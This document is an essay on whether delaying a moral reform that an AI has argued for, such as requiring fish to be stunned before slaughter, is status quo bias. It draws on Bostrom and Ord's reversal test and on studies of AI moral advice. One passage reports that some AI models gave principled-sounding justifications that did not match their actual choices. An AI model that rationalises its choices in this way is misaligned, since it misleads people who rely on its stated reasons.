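# Is it status quo bias to delay moral reforms that an AI has argued for?

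## What is the charge that waiting is a bias?

A moral reform is a change in law or common practice that people make because they judge the present practice wrong. Society rarely adopts a reform as soon as the arguments for it are known. There is usually a review period in which people check the arguments, and they often disagree as much about how long it should last as about the reform itself. Advocates of quick action tend to say that their opponents are only attached to what they are used to. Psychologists and economists call such an attachment status quo bias when nothing justifies it, and they have measured it in experiments since the 1980s. The dispute has changed because AI systems can now write moral arguments of professional quality.

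Suppose a country allows fish farms to kill fish without first stunning them, which means making them unconscious with an electric current or a blow to the head. The fish die awake, in air, on ice or from a cut to the gills, and this can take minutes. An AI model argues, roughly, that the practice is seriously wrong because fish can suffer, stunning would prevent most of the suffering of slaughter at a small cost, and it is seriously wrong to cause severe suffering that one could prevent at a small cost. Ethicists, fish physiologists and the farmers' own association examine the argument, and nobody can refute it. Some people want the law to require stunning now. Others admit they can't answer the argument but still want a review of several years before anything changes. The first group accuses the second of status quo bias for wanting to wait.

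### What AI systems can do in moral argument

The case is invented, but AI systems already do most of what it requires. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Readers rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct, according to *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026).

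Some of those columns may have been in the model's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by using twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. Their 187 judges included business students and a small panel of academics and clergy, and none of them knew which advice came from the machine. The judges found the two sources about equally useful, and preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of direct comparisons. The academics and clergy preferred it in 55.5%, but only eleven of them made direct comparisons, too few to be conclusive. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current ones probably do better.

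Both studies measure what readers think of advice, and readers can like a text for its style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with undergraduates, attributes the model's apparent advantage to style.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had AI models write rubrics, or lists of the points that a good analysis should cover, for moral dilemmas that professional philosophers had already written rubrics for. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. On another 100 cases, chosen to favour the philosophers, eleven models together raised 5,748 points that the human lists lacked and missed 2,542 that the human lists had. Much of what the models added was advice on how to frame a dilemma and reason through it. On consequences, harms and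 benefits, the models and the philosophers were about even. The test may also be fairly easy to pass, since a very small model with three billion parameters covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points. Still, any flaw in the fish argument is unlikely to be that the model forgot an obvious consideration.

Philosophers have begun to publish work written by AI. In July 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article by Simon Goldstein that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written in full. The journal knew this, as Svensson (2026) reports in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a working prototype that gathers sources, builds arguments, tests them against objections and uses the proof checker Lean on the steps its makers have formalized. The fish case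 remains hypothetical only in supposing that every attempt at refutation fails.

### Status quo bias and the experiments on it

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses the term for the tendency to prefer an option for that reason, appropriately or not, and argues that this tendency is sometimes perfectly rational. The people who want stunning now use "bias" as a criticism, so they need Bostrom and Ord's definition. But the experiments mostly show the tendency, and calling it an error requires a further argument that nothing justified the preference.

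In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, students chose how to invest money inherited from a great-uncle. The options were a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, and that the taxes and fees for switching were insignificant. When the inheritance was cash, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. The share was 47% when bonds were the existing investment and 21% when the existing investment was something else.

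The 47% is nine students out of nineteen, so this one question proves little. The pattern across the questionnaire is what counts. In 46 of 66 comparisons an option did best when it was the current one, less well in the neutral version and worst when it was an alternative to something else. From the pooled answers Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated the size of the effect. If *N* is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then

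- share when the option is the current one ≈ 0.17 + 0.83*N*
- share when another option is the current one ≈ 0.83*N*

When two options are equally popular (*N* = 0.5), about 59% of people choose the one labeled as current. This advantage shrinks as *N* grows, so it is largest for options that few people would otherwise pick.

We can use the first of these two lines to estimate how much the charge could explain. Suppose 55% of the public want farms to go on killing fish without stunning while a review runs. The line implies that about 46% would want this if it were not the current practice, which is no longer a majority. If 90% want it, the corrected figure is still about 88%. A bias of this size could reverse a narrow majority but not explain a large one. These estimates are rough because they apply results about inheritances to slaughter law, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the effect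 to be stronger outside the classroom, where habit, past commitments and pressure from colleagues add to it.

In one of their questions, students played a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and the farmers around it. If the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, they gave it 153,000 on average. If the precedent was 200,000 they gave 183,000, and if it was 300,000 they gave 200,000. The facts about who needed the water were the same each time. In the discussions afterwards, most students accepted that the group as a whole had shown the bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves. Someone who favours a long review therefore cannot rule out the bias just because they notice no attachment to the old way.

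In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in a preregistered study with two groups of American online participants, one of 311 people and one of 316. They estimated that the original experiments had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size those experiments reported. The bias appeared again in three of the four questions: a budget split between two road safety programmes, the inheritance, and a choice among college jobs. For the inheritance, the differences were in the expected direction, but several were not statistically significant. The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, gave little or no support.

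Xiao and colleagues suggest a reason for the exception. Changing the colour takes only a word to the dealer and holds no surprises, while a new job can mean moving house and learning too late that one dislikes the place. If they are right, some of what these experiments measure is a response to costs and uncertainties that people read into the question, which looks much less like a mistake. This also matters for the fish, because changing slaughter law has real costs and uncertainties.

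Larger gaps appear when people have lived with the option. Bostrom and Ord report a survey of California electricity customers by Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991). One group of households had reliable service, the other had much less reliable service, and both chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the households with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable package. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable package. Xiao and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of car insurance in two American states by Johnson and colleagues (1993). When offered lower premiums in return for a reduced right to sue, 75% of Pennsylvanians kept the full right. Only 20% of people in New Jersey would pay more to obtain it.

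The two sets of households, or the people of two neighbouring states, probably did not have such different tastes to begin with. Part of the gap may not be bias, since a household with frequent power cuts may have organised its life around them. That explanation works less well for moral judgment. Bostrom and Ord point out that someone who has to say which outcome is ethically better cannot defend the answer by saying they are fond of the familiar one.

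One cause of the existing option's advantage is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. A move to stunning is a loss for farms that must buy equipment and for shoppers who may pay more, while the suffering it prevents is a gain, and the gain goes to fish. The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall add two cruder mechanisms. People take a thing's existence as a sign that it is good, and they think better of it the longer it has existed. People have killed fish without stunning them for as long as they have caught fish, so few practices are older. Long survival can be real evidence for a practice when many people have examined it and found it acceptable, but in this case they mostly examined taste, price and safety, and seldom what the fish went through.

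No one in these experiments faced a moral question or had to decide how long to wait before a change, but the results make it reasonable to suspect that waiting is a bias.

### The charge in premises

Set out in steps, the argument against the people who want a review is this:

1. People overvalue what exists. They tend to favour an option because it is the current one.
2. Those who favour waiting would not favour it if the positions were reversed. Had farms always stunned their fish, these same people would not accept years of killing without stunning while a review went on.
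3. Waiting prolongs a harm. In every year of review, farms kill more fish that are awake.
4. So anyone who has to decide the matter should discount the preference for waiting.

The first premise is about people in general, so the second has to show that this person's preference comes from the general tendency. Nebel reasons that if someone would drop a preference on learning that the preferred outcome was not the status quo, that is good evidence that they preferred it because it was the status quo. The reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord designed to detect the bias, applies a similar idea by asking about a change in the opposite direction.

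Whether premise 2 is true depends on what the people who want to wait are taken to favour. If they favour killing fish without stunning for the next few years, the premise is probably true of most of them, since they would find a proposal to stop stunning bizarre in a world where every farm did it. But they can reply that they favour a rule of checking an argument properly before changing the law because of it. That rule is the same in both worlds, although it protects unstunned killing in one and stunning in the other. The main dispute over premise 2 is whether this reply answers the charge or only describes the bias in more flattering words. That depends on whether the rule has a justification that is not ultimately just a liking for what exists.

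Premise 3, that waiting prolongs a harm, depends on the unstated assumption that the argument about the fish is right. The people who want a review have conceded only that they cannot show the argument to be wrong. An advocate of stunning can repair the premise by saying that waiting *risks* prolonging a harm, which is still a weighty consideration with several years of slaughter at stake. But the conclusion then depends on how probable the harm is.

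The conclusion is also weaker than people who make the accusation sometimes suppose. Discounting a preference means giving it less weight as a guide to what is right, which is not itself a reason to stun fish. That reason has to come from the argument about suffering, which would be just as strong if nobody had status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord also note that people accused of a bias against the new can accuse reformers of a bias in its favour. That bias would be worth looking for when a striking argument comes from a new kind of source and supports a reform that people can join today.

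### The opposing claim

The people who want the review have an argument too, and it does not rely on affection for the old practice:

1. An argument that nobody can refute may still be false.
2. Flaws in arguments come to light when people with different kinds of knowledge have time to look for them.
3. A reform that starts before they have looked may rest on a mistake, and it imposes its costs either way.
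4. So a review period does necessary work, and a preference for one is a preference for finding out.

An argument can be wrong even if nobody can refute it. This is easy to accept in the abstract but easy to forget when faced with a good argument. "Nobody can refute it" always means that the people who have tried so far, with the knowledge they had, did not succeed. Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that motion is impossible. For some two thousand years nobody had a fully satisfactory answer, but people were still right to believe that things move.

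A review would have plenty to examine in the fish case. Whether fish suffer in the minutes before death is partly a question for physiologists, and the answer may vary between salmon and carp. Whether stunning prevents the suffering is a technical question. Tests might show, for instance, that a common type of electric equipment leaves some fish paralysed but awake, and then the second step of the argument would fail for farms that use it. A proof checker such as the one in Pensatura would not have caught this, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true.

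Readers have further reason for care when an AI wrote the argument. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training language models to produce good moral arguments by rewarding argument quality, and notes the danger that such training selects for how arguments sound. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), some of the 13 models studied gave highly principled justifications that did not match their choices. The fish argument's soundness does not depend on what went on inside the model that wrote it, but the mismatch matters more to readers who cannot judge the argument for themselves and rely on its source.

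Such readers can ordinarily go by other signs. Publication in a demanding journal is some evidence that the reasoning is good, and so is the effort put in by a colleague whose judgment they know. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that there is less reason to take a text seriously if a language model wrote it and a person merely approved it. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals, and that AI-written referee reports have turned up as well. If arguments arrive faster than competent people can examine them, more will stand unrefuted because nobody has examined them.

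This claim has its own weakness at the second step, because people will find flaws during a review only if they look for them, for example by commissioning a physiologist or testing the equipment. Checking also doesn't require the old practice to continue. Physiologists could examine the argument just as well in a country that had already told its farms to stun their fish, subject to repeal if the argument failed. People who want to wait still have to explain why killing without stunning should be the practice in force during the review. They may point out that a farm that closes because of the cost of the equipment will not reopen when somebody finds the flaw. Advocates of stunning can answer that the findings will come too late for fish killed while conscious during the review.

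## How does the reversal test work?

People on each side of a reform can accuse the other of bias, so Bostrom and Ord wanted a test that would give such accusations a firmer basis. Their example, from medical ethics, is whether it would be good to raise human intelligence.

### An odd question about intelligence

Suppose doctors could raise people's intelligence safely and affordably by genetic engineering. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance, leaving open whether using the technology would break some moral duty. Nobody can calculate the answer, because we don't know what a more intelligent society would do, and even if we did, we might not know how to weigh the good results against the bad. So people rely on intuition, which a bias can affect without anyone noticing.

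Opponents of enhancement worry that more intelligent people would get bored more quickly, compete more fiercely and invent more destructive weapons, or that people who had the treatment would oppress those who did not. Some also doubt the benefits. The bioethicist Søren Holm argued that such an improvement raises a person's social status only until most other people have it too. Supporters find such doubts puzzling, because almost everyone approves of education, which also aims to make people think better.

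Bostrom and Ord ask opponents of raising intelligence whether it would be good to *lower* everyone's intelligence by some safe method. Most would say no. If a little more intelligence would make things worse, and a little less would too, then the present level is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than every level near it.

If we plot the goodness of the consequences, *V*(*x*), against the level of intelligence, *x*, the curve may rise and fall several times, and the local optima are the tops of its hills. Everywhere else, except where the curve is flat, a small change in one direction would make the consequences better. There are many possible levels and only a few hilltops, so if we know nothing about how the present level came about, it would be surprising to find it on one.

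The whole argument goes like this:

1. Someone judges that a small increase in a quantity would have bad consequences overall.
2. The same person judges that a small decrease would also have bad consequences overall.
3. Together, these judgments imply that the present value is a local optimum.
4. Few values are local optima, so it is unlikely that the present value is one, unless something explains why it should be.
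5. The person therefore owes an explanation, and if they can't give one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Usually the person who proposes a change has to justify it. In the reversal test, a person who rejects both a change and the opposite change has to justify keeping things as they are.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, and an example from the philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, shows why. Most people oppose raising a speed limit from 60 to 70 miles per hour, and suppose they also oppose lowering it to 50. If engineers chose 60 after comparing deaths and journey times at several speeds, opponents can cite that comparison to explain why 60 is better than both alternatives. Nobody chose the average level of human intelligence in this way. Bostrom and Ord say their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about altering human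 beings, and suggest this is because we have had more practice thinking about economic changes. Another possible reason is that governments have adjusted their economic policies many times, which makes it less surprising if some of them are near a local optimum.

Some opponents of enhancement pass the reversal test. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he values being open to what we did not choose. Bostrom and Ord read him as holding that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. On that reading, he would welcome a reduction in that influence, so he does not have to explain why the current level would happen to be best. Bostrom and Ord are more critical of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council listed possible problems with much longer lives,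 added that it would not want to shorten lives either, and denied that the present average was ideal, but it did not pursue the subject further. Bostrom and Ord think the Council should have given an argument if it believed that both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse than the present one.

EA Forum's *Reversal test* describes a simpler heuristic with a similar name, which involves swapping the two options. Someone thinking of moving to a new city imagines already living there, and asks whether they would move to the city where they actually live. The charge against the people who want a review of the fish argument relies on this kind of swap, because it requires them to imagine a world where farms have always stunned their fish. Unlike Bostrom and Ord's test, which needs a quantity that can go up or down, a swap needs only two options.

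### Four ways to defend the present value

Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the present value can sometimes meet the burden of proof. They consider four ways of doing it for intelligence and reject them all:

- Evolutionary adaptation: natural selection may have brought a trait to its best value, as it probably did with the size of the heart relative to the body. They answer that food is now plentiful and that surgeons can deliver babies with large heads, so old obstacles to bigger brains matter less, and that evolution selects for reproduction rather than for good lives.
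- Transition costs: the metric system may be better than American units and still not worth the trouble of switching. They answer that society would pay the costs of adjusting to higher intelligence once and enjoy the benefits permanently.
- Risk: the possible losses may be larger than the possible gains. They answer that unexpected results can also be unexpectedly good, and that cleverer people might prevent pandemics and other disasters.
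- Person-affecting ethics, in the form they discuss: what matters is benefiting people who exist already or will exist whatever we decide, so we have no general reason to create cleverer people. They answer that people who already exist could benefit too, just as they would lose by eating lead paint and becoming slightly less intelligent.

Whether transition costs justify resisting a change depends on how large the costs and benefits are, and nobody can measure most of them. Bostrom and Ord admit that people have to judge this balance by intuition, which status quo bias can distort. So they offer an extended version, the double reversal test, which includes transition costs in the judgment.

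### The poisoned water supply

A dangerous chemical gets into a society's water. It can't be removed, there is no other source of water, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly the amount the chemical will lower it. Most people would agree that the society should use the therapy to keep intelligence where it was.

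Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. People will slowly recover from the brain damage, and because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than people were before the accident. The society could prevent this by pouring more poison into the water or giving everyone minor brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd, and it is hard to disagree. But if the society does nothing, it ends up where it would have been if everyone had had the therapy and there had never been any poison. So if it is good to let intelligence rise in the story, it should be good to raise it in our own world.

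The story works because "status quo" can mean either the present value of the quantity or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two usually coincide. If we do nothing about intelligence, for example, it stays roughly where it is. In the story they differ, because people who want to keep the present value have to act when the poison arrives and again when it disappears. Someone who favours the therapy at the start but opposes any reversal at the end has protected the present value once, then given it up when keeping it required a strange intervention. Philosophical Disquisitions takes such a switch as a sign that the person's attachment to the present value is unprincipled.

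Bostrom and Ord claim that the second judgment already takes account of all four replies. Transition costs are the clearest case. When the poison fades, schools have to redesign their lessons for cleverer children, just as they would after ordinary enhancement. Someone who still thinks the society should let intelligence rise must think the benefits outweigh these costs.

The inference is not quite watertight, though, and a little algebra shows where it could leak. Let *B* be the benefit of the higher level of intelligence, *T* the cost of adjusting to it, *C* the cost of the therapy and *R* the cost of reversing it. Then:

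- it is right not to reverse the therapy when *B* − *T* > −*R*
- it is right to enhance people when there was never any poison if *B* − *T* > *C*

The first condition is easier to satisfy. Bostrom and Ord make *C* small by supposing that the therapy is safe and affordable. But their examples of ways to reverse it are poison and brain surgery. These are dangerous and unpleasant, so *R* is large, and someone might refuse them for that reason alone. We can fix this by imagining a free, harmless pill that returns people to the old level. I suspect most people would still refuse it, so the conclusion about intelligence probably stands. For a quantity whose benefits are less obvious, people might well accept a harmless reversal.

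Bostrom and Ord concede that the two situations may differ in ways unrelated to consequences, since society raises intelligence in one and lets it rise in the other. They also concede that people might have got used to the therapy by the time the poison fades, but they think this effect is too small to matter.

The double reversal test does not always favour change. Bostrom and Ord imagine a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and nobody would gain much if everyone grew. If something threatened to make people shorter, we might have reason to give them growth hormone, and when the threat passed we might have reason to stop. Both choices keep people at their present height, and a person who makes them has a good reason for doing so.

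In a 2009 chapter on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Christian Weidemann accepts that the double reversal test is sometimes useful but objects that it can confuse the issue, because the practical moral question for many proposed enhancements may be how the costs of transition compare with the benefits. The objection is fair, since the story of the poison draws out a single overall judgment without showing what the costs are, who would bear them or how to reduce them.

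### Limits that Bostrom and Ord admit

Both tests need a quantity that varies continuously, such as intelligence, height or lifespan. Many moral questions aren't framed in terms of one. A law either permits farms to kill fish without stunning them or forbids it. If the law permits it, the only change in the opposite direction from forbidding it would be to ban stunning. To use either test, we have to find a quantity that the law affects, such as how many minutes a fish stays conscious during slaughter.

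The tests also concern only consequences. Someone who thinks that genetic enhancement is a form of tyranny over the unborn can oppose it while accepting that its results would be good. Bostrom and Ord say that their method can check such a view only where it relies on claims about consequences. This limit applies to the fish case too, because the argument for stunning rests on the wrongness of causing severe suffering as well as on the amount of suffering.

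The reversal test gives weaker evidence of status quo bias when the changes are large. Suppose the best level of some quantity is 105 and the present level is 100. A rise to 103 would be an improvement, but a rise to 130 would leave us 25 away from the best level instead of 5, and a fall to 70 would leave us 35 away. Someone could reject both large changes without believing that the present level happens to be the best one, although they should still welcome the small rise.

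Equality is another exception. If a person of average welfare becomes better or worse off, society becomes less equal, so as far as equality goes their present position is a local optimum.

Failing the test is a reason to suspect bias but does not prove bias. Bostrom and Ord state this in their definition, but elsewhere they infer that if people's judgments change after the test, bias had affected the earlier judgments. That inference is hasty. A person may change their mind because the odd question raised a new consideration, or out of embarrassment at having no answer ready.

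### Attempts that backfire

The argument about hilltops compares different values of a quantity but leaves out what happens when people try to move from one value to another.

That omission matters because attempts can backfire and leave things worse than they were. Someone may believe that the ideal level of intelligence is well above ours, and so deny that we are at a local optimum, but still oppose every attempt to reach that level because they expect the attempts to go wrong. The argument about local optima doesn't answer this person, who doubts only that we know how to get there.

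Suppose a new law tells farms to shorten the time fish stay conscious during slaughter, and many farms buy equipment that paralyses the fish but leaves them awake, because it is cheap. Inspectors see motionless fish and are satisfied, and workers then gut fish that can still feel it. Someone who expected this could oppose the law, and also oppose making the fish's deaths longer, without thinking that the present number of minutes is ideal.

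If the danger of backfiring counts as an answer to the reversal test, defenders of the present practice need to show only that the available ways of changing it would probably do harm, not that it is better than every similar alternative. Bostrom and Ord's reply about risk partly addresses this danger, but they are mainly concerned with uncertainty about whether a higher value of the parameter would be better. They also assume that the enhancement is medically safe. A society deciding about a real treatment could not make that assumption, which excludes the most obvious way for the enhancement to backfire.

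That may be a little too light, because an attempt can be more likely to do harm than good and still be worth making. If it has a 60% chance of making things worse by 1 unit and a 40% chance of making them better by 10, the expected gain is 3.4 units (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1). Bostrom and Ord's comparison of expected gains with expected losses works better here because it counts the size of each outcome, so it makes sense to keep their standard and apply it to attempts.

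Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. He also argues that they should modify their account of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes, and that they overlooked one way of meeting that burden.

The reversal test can fail when people disagree about whether a change will backfire. If one side thinks a treatment probably will, the other thinks it probably won't, and no evidence or argument can decide between them, the doubters can always meet the burden by citing their own estimate. But Bostrom and Ord point out that people may find it easier to imagine the dangers of a new thing than its benefits, so status quo bias could be what makes the doubters' estimate so high. If so, the test fails in just the cases where the bias is hardest to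 see. The disagreement about stunning equipment is easier to resolve because the equipment can be tested.

### Can one reverse the burden of proof?

Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science, rejects the whole approach in *If and Then*, which criticises ethical debate about technologies that may never exist. He complains that people begin by saying "if we could do this" and soon argue as though we were about to do it. He accuses Bostrom and Ord of a false dichotomy, in which one must either believe that human nature is already at its best or endorse enhancement.

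Nordmann also thinks Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Those who warn about global warming have to produce evidence that the danger is real, but Bostrom and Ord expect people who do not want to prepare for an unknowable future to justify themselves. Nordmann compares this with creationists who argue that biologists, since they can't offer absolute proof of evolution, should accept creationism as one more unproven theory.

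The accusation of a false dichotomy is mostly unfair. Someone can reject enhancement because of transition costs or the risk of backfiring without believing that human nature is perfect, and Bostrom and Ord explicitly allow for the first of these reasons. There is also an important difference between their argument and creationism. Creationists demand proof from people who already have overwhelming evidence, while Bostrom and Ord give an independent reason, the rarity of local optima, to think their opponents' belief is unlikely. They also demand an explanation only from people who judge that both more and less intelligence would be worse, not from those who say "I don't know" or think the question too remote to deserve attention.

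*Burden of proof in bioethics*, however, criticises a common strategy in which a writer gives an initial case for a policy, assigns the burden of proof to its opponents, and concludes that society should accept the policy if they fail to meet it. The reversal test does not justify that conclusion. If an opponent can't explain their preference, we should trust that preference less, but we still need to know whether the policy is good.

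Nordmann's deeper objection is to the double reversal test. He admits that his complaint about the false dichotomy does not straightforwardly apply to it. But he thinks the test shows that Bostrom and Ord treat a human being as a collection of separate parameters that can be optimised in isolation, and ignore ethical approaches that start from people's historical situation. Janhonen similarly argues in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) that psychology, society and nature are closely connected, so a habit of resisting change may be valuable in ways we miss when we examine one parameter at a time. He adds that people are not mistaken merely because they cannot state their reason for keeping things as they are.

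These connections are real, and they can produce local optima. For example, people built their doors and cars to fit their present height, so that height suits them. But someone who relies on such connections to defend a present practice should be able to name some of them, as Bostrom and Ord do for height. The connections can also count against the present practice, because changing two connected quantities together may make things better even when changing either one alone would make things worse. Janhonen's last point is true, but it conflicts only with Bostrom and Ord's bolder claims, since there can be reason to suspect a mistake even where there is none.

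Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*, argues that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on attitudes to new technology, and that forces pushing towards unwarranted optimism may be just as strong. He calls these forces "progress bias" and proposes a separate test for them. Bostrom and Ord's test would miss an enthusiast who overrates a new treatment, because the enthusiast favours change in only one direction and so passes.

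### The test applied to the fish's last minutes

With these qualifications, the test still shows that someone should trust their preference less if they judge that small changes in either direction would have bad consequences, can't name anything that would have brought the quantity to its best value, and have no good evidence that trying to change it would backfire.

Few people think it would be better if farmed fish stayed conscious for longer while dying. Anyone who also opposes shortening that time has to explain why its present length is best. Farms did not arrive at that length by accident, because they have had every reason to find the cheapest way to kill a fish. But they kept costs low without considering what the fish went through, much as evolution favoured reproduction regardless of whether lives went well. The present length may be best for the farms' finances, but that is no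 reason to expect it to be best overall.

An opponent of stunning can still answer that the equipment costs too much or that it would leave fish paralysed but awake, and both claims can be investigated. People who want a review can answer more easily, because they do not claim that the present number of minutes is best. They defend a waiting period before the law changes, which is a different quantity.

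## What does the test show about the speed of moral change?

To use the reversal test on people who want a review, we need a quantity that captures what they want. In the fish case, it could be the share of farmed fish that farms stun, the length of the review, or the strength of the evidence that society demands before it acts.

### Choosing what to reverse

Suppose farms already stun 30% of their fish because some customers ask for it. To apply the test, we ask whether 40% would be better, and whether 20% would be. Someone who rejects both has to explain why 30% is best, and "that is what farms already do" is a poor explanation. But most people who want to wait would say that 40% is probably better than 30%, and that they want to be surer before the law forces every farm to comply. They pass the test, and would pass even if they wanted the review to last fifty years.

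A government could require stunning on only the largest fish farms, or pay a few farms to try it, and the results would inform the review. Someone who rejects every such partial step has to explain why the share of fish that are stunned should stay at exactly 30% until the review ends.

The premise that few values are local optima does not hold for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to have a law that covers all farms. On a smooth curve with one peak and a hundred small steps, the chance that the current value is the peak is about one in a hundred. If the curve is completely jagged, so that each value is good or bad independently of its neighbours, a value in the middle is better than both neighbours one time in three. With only two options, the existing one is the better of the two half the time, so believing that it is better needs no special explanation.

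Bostrom and Ord suggest getting round this by applying the test to pairs of policies when a decision involves several. Once a society has allowed an enhancement, for example, one can ask whether it should also adopt a measure that increases inequality, and if not, why the existing amount of redistribution should be best. A stunning law also contains numbers that can go up or down: how strong the current must be, how small a farm must be to escape the rule, how many seconds may pass before a fish is unconscious, and the date the law takes effect. Of these, the date matters to people who want a review, so testing it means asking again how long the review should be.

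The test is harder to apply to the strength of evidence a society demands, because no government has written down how sure it must be before it acts on a moral argument. People can still ask whether society should demand more evidence or less. Someone who rejects both changes can often reasonably reply that the right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that this has not changed. A bias is more likely to show in uneven standards. If a country changes its fish slaughter rules after one good study on taste, but wants ten studies before it changes them for the welfare of the fish, the difference needs an explanation.

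A higher standard of evidence usually requires a longer review, because finding more evidence takes time. AI can shorten a review without lowering the standard. Suppose reviews of this kind have usually taken six years, with four spent writing and answering objections and two spent on experiments on fish. If AI systems can produce and answer most of the objections in a few weeks, a review of the same depth would take a little over two years. A government that still took six would either be checking the argument more thoroughly than before or leaving it unexamined for nearly four years.

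So a person can't simply ask for the usual review, just as nobody in Bostrom and Ord's story of the poisoned water could keep intelligence at its old level by doing nothing. They have to choose between the usual number of years and the usual amount of checking. Anyone who chooses the usual number of years should be able to explain what the extra checking is for.

### Six years, five years, four years

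The test is best applied to the length of the review, because the dispute is about length and any length can be made slightly longer or shorter. Someone who wants a six-year review usually thinks that a much shorter or much longer one would be worse. That is reasonable, because an afternoon is too short to find out whether carp suffer, and a century would be too long to leave them suffering if they do. As with intelligence, rejecting large changes in both directions doesn't commit anyone to believing that the present value is best.

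Small changes in length are more revealing. Someone who says that five years and seven years would both be worse than six is claiming to know the best length with a precision that nobody has. Most people would say instead that five years would do about as well. We can then ask them about four years, then three, until they say that a further cut would do damage and have to name what the review would lose. Perhaps physiologists need eighteen months to measure brain activity in salmon and carp as they die, and inspectors need another six to test the equipment on working farms. That would justify two years. A person meets the burden of proof by drawing up such a schedule, whatever its length, and not by repeating that these things take time.

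It also matters how the usual length came about. Governments seldom choose the pace of a moral reform by comparing alternatives, as engineers might for a speed limit. The Dutch ban on farming mink for their fur is an example. The Dutch government described the ban's history in an explanatory memorandum, Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet verbod pelsdierhouderij in verband met een vervroegde beëindiging* (2020).

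In July 1999 a majority of the Dutch lower house of parliament asked the government to prepare an end to commercial mink farming. They reasoned that mink naturally live alone, so farming harms their welfare, and that fur production does not justify this harm. The government introduced a bill in October 2001, but a new cabinet withdrew it in January 2003. Van Velzen, a member of parliament, introduced another in October 2006. The ban took effect in January 2013, thirteen and a half years after the first vote, and existing farmers had until January 2024 to stop.

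The moral case for the ban hardly changed in that time. Much of the delay came from a change of government and the wait for somebody to start again, not from checking the argument. The European Union has been slow too. In 2023, 1.5 million citizens asked it to ban fur farming, and the European Commission promised to announce by March 2026 whether it would propose a ban or stricter welfare standards. Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages de* (2026) reported in late September that the Commission had announced nothing. The Commission may have had good reasons, but missing the deadline doesn't show that it had decided a longer review would be better.

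There is also some evidence that haste does harm. When the coronavirus spread among mink in 2020, the Danish government ordered farmers to kill every animal, then discovered that it had no legal power to order the killing of healthy herds. The Dutch government wrote its emergency law without the usual online public consultation, and the Council of State, which advises on bills, said in Staatscourant (2020) that the bill needed further consideration. Both governments had a reason to hurry because they were responding to an epidemic, but the examples still support the view that a process can be too fast. They don't support any particular number of years.

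### Has the pace adapted to its task?

Defenders of the present pace may answer that nobody needed to choose it. On this view, societies that changed their morals too quickly suffered upheavals, those that never changed fell behind, and over many generations the survivors settled on a workable speed. This is a version of the evolutionary adaptation argument, which Bostrom and Ord considered and rejected in the case of intelligence.

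They accept the argument for a trait if four things hold: the trait plays the same role today as it did in the distant past, its trade-offs have not changed, evolution had enough time to find its best value, and it does as much for human well-being now as it once did for reproduction. A taste for sugar does not meet these conditions, because it helped people when food was scarce but harms them now that chocolate is easy to get.

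The pace of moral reform does badly on all four counts:

- Its role has changed. People developed their habits of slow consideration when a new moral argument took a person months or years to write, and others took years to answer it.
- The trade-offs have changed as well, because AI systems can now do part of the checking at little cost.
- There has been little time for trial and error. A country goes through only a few large moral reforms in a century, and each differs so much from the last that it is hard to learn from the results which speed was best.
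- The people who could punish a government for moving too quickly were farmers, shoppers and voters. Fish could not punish it for moving too slowly.

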